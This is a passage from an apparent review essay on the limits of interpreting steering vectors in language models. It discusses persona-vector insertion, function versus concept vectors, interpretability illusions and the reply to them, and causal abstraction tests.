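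The persona's text was still in the prompt during that test. When Xu deleted it and inserted the sum into the bare prompt, very little of the persona returned. For longer personas, the median divergence from the answer given with the persona's text was 3.05 without the insertion and 2.84 with it. Inserting the sum at up to nine layers did not help. Even the real activation, copied from a run with the persona's text, only reduced the divergence to 2.64, so the failure has little to do with whether the shifts add up. The model keeps attending to the persona's description while it writes its answer, and one activation can't replace that text.

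This also weakens the positive result. If the persona's text is available, later layers can recover the persona from it, whatever the substituted activation contains. Xu counted how many of 24 answers included at least one word typical of the persona. The count was 16 with the normal prompt, 14 with the substituted sum, and still 15 after subtracting the persona shift. Only removing the text lowered it substantially, to 1.

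Most steering methods avoid the problem by adding their vector at every token the model generates, so Xu's experiment doesn't imply that they will fail. But it does show that a vector made from persona prompts doesn't capture how those prompts work.

### Performing a task and representing a concept

A direction can reliably control a behavior without representing the concept it is named after. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations between words, such as antonym, synonym and cause and effect. Each prompt gives a few examples, such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", and the model has to continue the pattern. The researchers wrote each relation in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They tested four Llama and Qwen models on 50 prompts for each combination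 of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

The researchers then chose attention heads in two ways. The first was by causal effect. They took scrambled prompts, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", in which the examples no longer follow a rule. They replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of "dirty" rose. Adding the outputs of the most effective heads gives what they call a function vector.

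The second method is meant to find heads that represent the relation regardless of format. For each head, the researchers compared its outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether the outputs were more alike when both prompts used the same relation. They then added the outputs of the best heads to get a concept vector. In all four models, the two methods' top five heads did not overlap. A relation's function vector from open questions was nearly perpendicular to its function vector from multiple-choice questions.

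To see what each vector does, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B a prompt with three pairs of antonyms, then two translations into French, then the word "salty", so that the model could continue either pattern. Without steering, the model gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token's probability rose most when the researchers added an antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

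| Prompts used to make the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English open questions | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French open questions | "su", as in *sucré*, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The English function vector raises "sweet" by 56 points, but that result alone doesn't establish that the vector means "antonym". In the other two rows, the French vector also includes an instruction to answer in French, and the multiple-choice vector mostly prepares the model to write a bracketed letter. Testing a vector under the same conditions in which it was made can't reveal these extra instructions, because following them produces the kind of answer the test expects.

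The label "antonym" fits the concept vectors better than the function vectors. When the researchers gave the model Spanish antonyms, a concept vector made from English ones raised the probability of the right Spanish word. But concept vectors were generally weaker than function vectors when the formats matched, and they had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a pattern already in the prompt, while function vectors can make the model do the task without examples.

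Opiełka and colleagues also copied head outputs from one format into another, in case the first method had favored heads tied to a format. The top five heads again included function-vector heads but no concept-vector heads. However, this method changes one head at a time, so it can miss a head whose effect other heads duplicate. The researchers suggest that concept-vector heads may be a backup, or that they detect the task for function-vector heads to carry out. Concept vectors do have some causal role, since they steer the model in some settings.

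### Reaching the output by an unused path

The counterexample that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, in which an intervention succeeds through a normally idle part of the network, comes from a study of toy and real models. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It can arise when researchers copy part of an activation from one run into another. For a direction v of length one, the procedure is

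new activation = old activation + (source reading − old reading) × v

where each reading is the dot product of v with that run's activation.

Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first number, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. Only the third number carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero.

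Suppose the current input is 1, with activation (1, 0, 1), and the source input is 5, with activation (5, 0, 5). Let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which gives the third number no weight. The readings differ by 4/√2, so the procedure adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The procedure gets the input information from the first number and changes the output through the second, although neither number contributes to the output in a normal run.

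Steering works without the disconnected part. Adding (0, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1) also gives an output of 5. So if a vector steers a model as its label predicts, that isn't evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off as John is giving something to someone, so the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had traced this ability to a set of attention heads and found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Yet Makelov and colleagues found a direction in that MLP's hidden activation that affected the answer. Copying the activation's component along it between sentences with the names in opposite orders reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect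 the MLP's output, which is the kind of component the null-space argument is about, the reduction was only 13.5%. Copying the MLP's entire hidden activation slightly increased the preference for the right name.

The same search worked much better on the full activation after layer 8. The reduction there was 140.7%, enough to make the model usually prefer the wrong name, and it was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the relevant later heads can't read. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one those heads were most sensitive to. We therefore know which heads use this direction, which we don't know for most labeled steering vectors.

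### Was it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed the search method, object to the word "illusion". They applied the removal test to the direction (0, 0, 1) in the toy network, which both sides agree carries the signal. Part of this direction also has no effect on the output, because a fall in the second number can cancel a rise in the third. When that part is removed, copying from an input of 5 to an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. The test removes 80% of the effect, so it would wrongly reject this direction.

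Wu and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon is geometric. Activations need not vary along the directions that later layers read, so most useful directions will include some part that has no effect. They also consider the GPT-2 result too weak to count as a finding, because copying along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several model components often contribute to one answer, so one that shifts the preference by almost half may be important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

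The reply shows that the removal test can't settle the matter by itself, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Those weights had learned nothing about names, so it is hard to see how the direction could reveal something the MLP had learned. Both sides agree that researchers should test a direction on examples that weren't used to find it. Wu and colleagues criticize another of the original experiments, on factual knowledge, for fitting each direction to a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair.

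### Swapping an internal value

Causal abstraction is a more systematic way to compare a network with a proposed explanation. The explanation has to be a simple algorithm with named internal values, and researchers check whether changing those values in the network has the same effect as changing them in the algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The circuit checks whether the first two inputs match and whether the last two match, then outputs "yes" if both checks give the same result.

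| Run | First check | Second check | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 0, 0, 0, 1 | yes | no | no |
| Inputs 1, 0, 0, 0 | no | yes | no |
| First run, with the first check copied from the second run | no | no | yes |

Both original runs end in "no", but the swap produces "yes", which copying a finished answer from one run to the other could not do. Geiger and colleagues also describe a small neural network that computes the same function. Two of its hidden units hold equal values when the first two inputs match and different values when they don't. Copying these two values from the second run into the first also changes the network's output to "yes". When every such swap gives the same output in the circuit and the network, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network.

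A list of trait coefficients contains no algorithm to test in this way, so someone would have to propose one. For example, they might propose that a model predicting a Python function's return value first guesses and then checks the guess, with conscientiousness controlling how much it checks. Copying the conscientiousness value from a careful run into a careless one should then correct wrong first guesses and leave right ones unchanged. If it also changed many right guesses, the proposed algorithm would be wrong, even if the overall score improved.

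### When any algorithm fits

The test depends on how researchers match the algorithm's values to the network's activations. In the example, one check corresponds to two hidden units. In a large model, researchers usually have to search for the correspondence, and the search can be too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for it if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex.

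One assumption is that every input produces a different activation at every layer. A complicated enough mapping can then make the swaps succeed by computing the algorithm itself. It recovers the input from the activation, computes what the algorithm would output after a swap, and selects an activation that produces that output.

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. With a flexible mapping, swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time, even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear mapping, which only rotates the activation, swaps came close to 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their success rate roughly followed that model's improvement during training.

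This result favors simple mappings, but Sutter and colleagues admit they have no formal argument for preferring them, and some concepts may not have a linear form. Testing on new material is another safeguard. When the test sentences used different names from those used to find the flexible mapping, the swaps mostly failed.

A single concept direction is a very simple mapping, since its dot product with the activation gives one number. The objection is therefore weak against a swap test that succeeds along a fixed conscientiousness direction. It matters more for methods that learn a complicated rule for finding or applying a concept, because the rule may perform the computation credited to the model.

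### Explanations at a coarser level

Someone could reasonably reply that people often explain behavior without mentioning mechanisms. "She made the mistake because she was tired" can be a good explanation even if nobody knows how tiredness affected her neurons. Geiger and colleagues defend such explanations. They argue that unlimited recordings of a brain would still leave much of thought unexplained, and that the most useful account is often at a higher level. Computer scientists, for instance, can describe a learning algorithm without specifying its step size or how a program implements it. "The vector made the model more careful" might likewise be a good explanation without mentioning attention heads.

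A coarse explanation still has to work as a causal explanation. Following a common view in philosophy, Geiger and colleagues expect a causal explanation to identify what made a difference, show what would have happened otherwise, and give some control over the outcome. Named mixes offer control, and removal tests can show which terms made a difference. But named mixes are a weaker guide to what would have happened otherwise. A reader who sees two traits in a mix would expect to get both, but when Zeng and colleagues added pairs of trait vectors at full strength, both traits were often much weaker than when each vector was added alone.

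Causal abstraction also requires that different detailed states with the same coarse value have the same coarse effects. Temperature meets this requirement for a gas, because different arrangements of molecules at the same temperature and density produce the same pressure. "Evil" meets it only in part, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues' vectors all made a model more evil but led to different kinds of harm.

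"More conscientiousness" would be a sound coarse explanation of the coding recipe in *Steer2Adapt* if conscientiousness vectors from differently written prompts gave similar gains at the same strength, if a reader could predict the effect of halving the coefficient, and if both results held for new kinds of programming questions. Researchers could establish these three things without identifying any attention heads.
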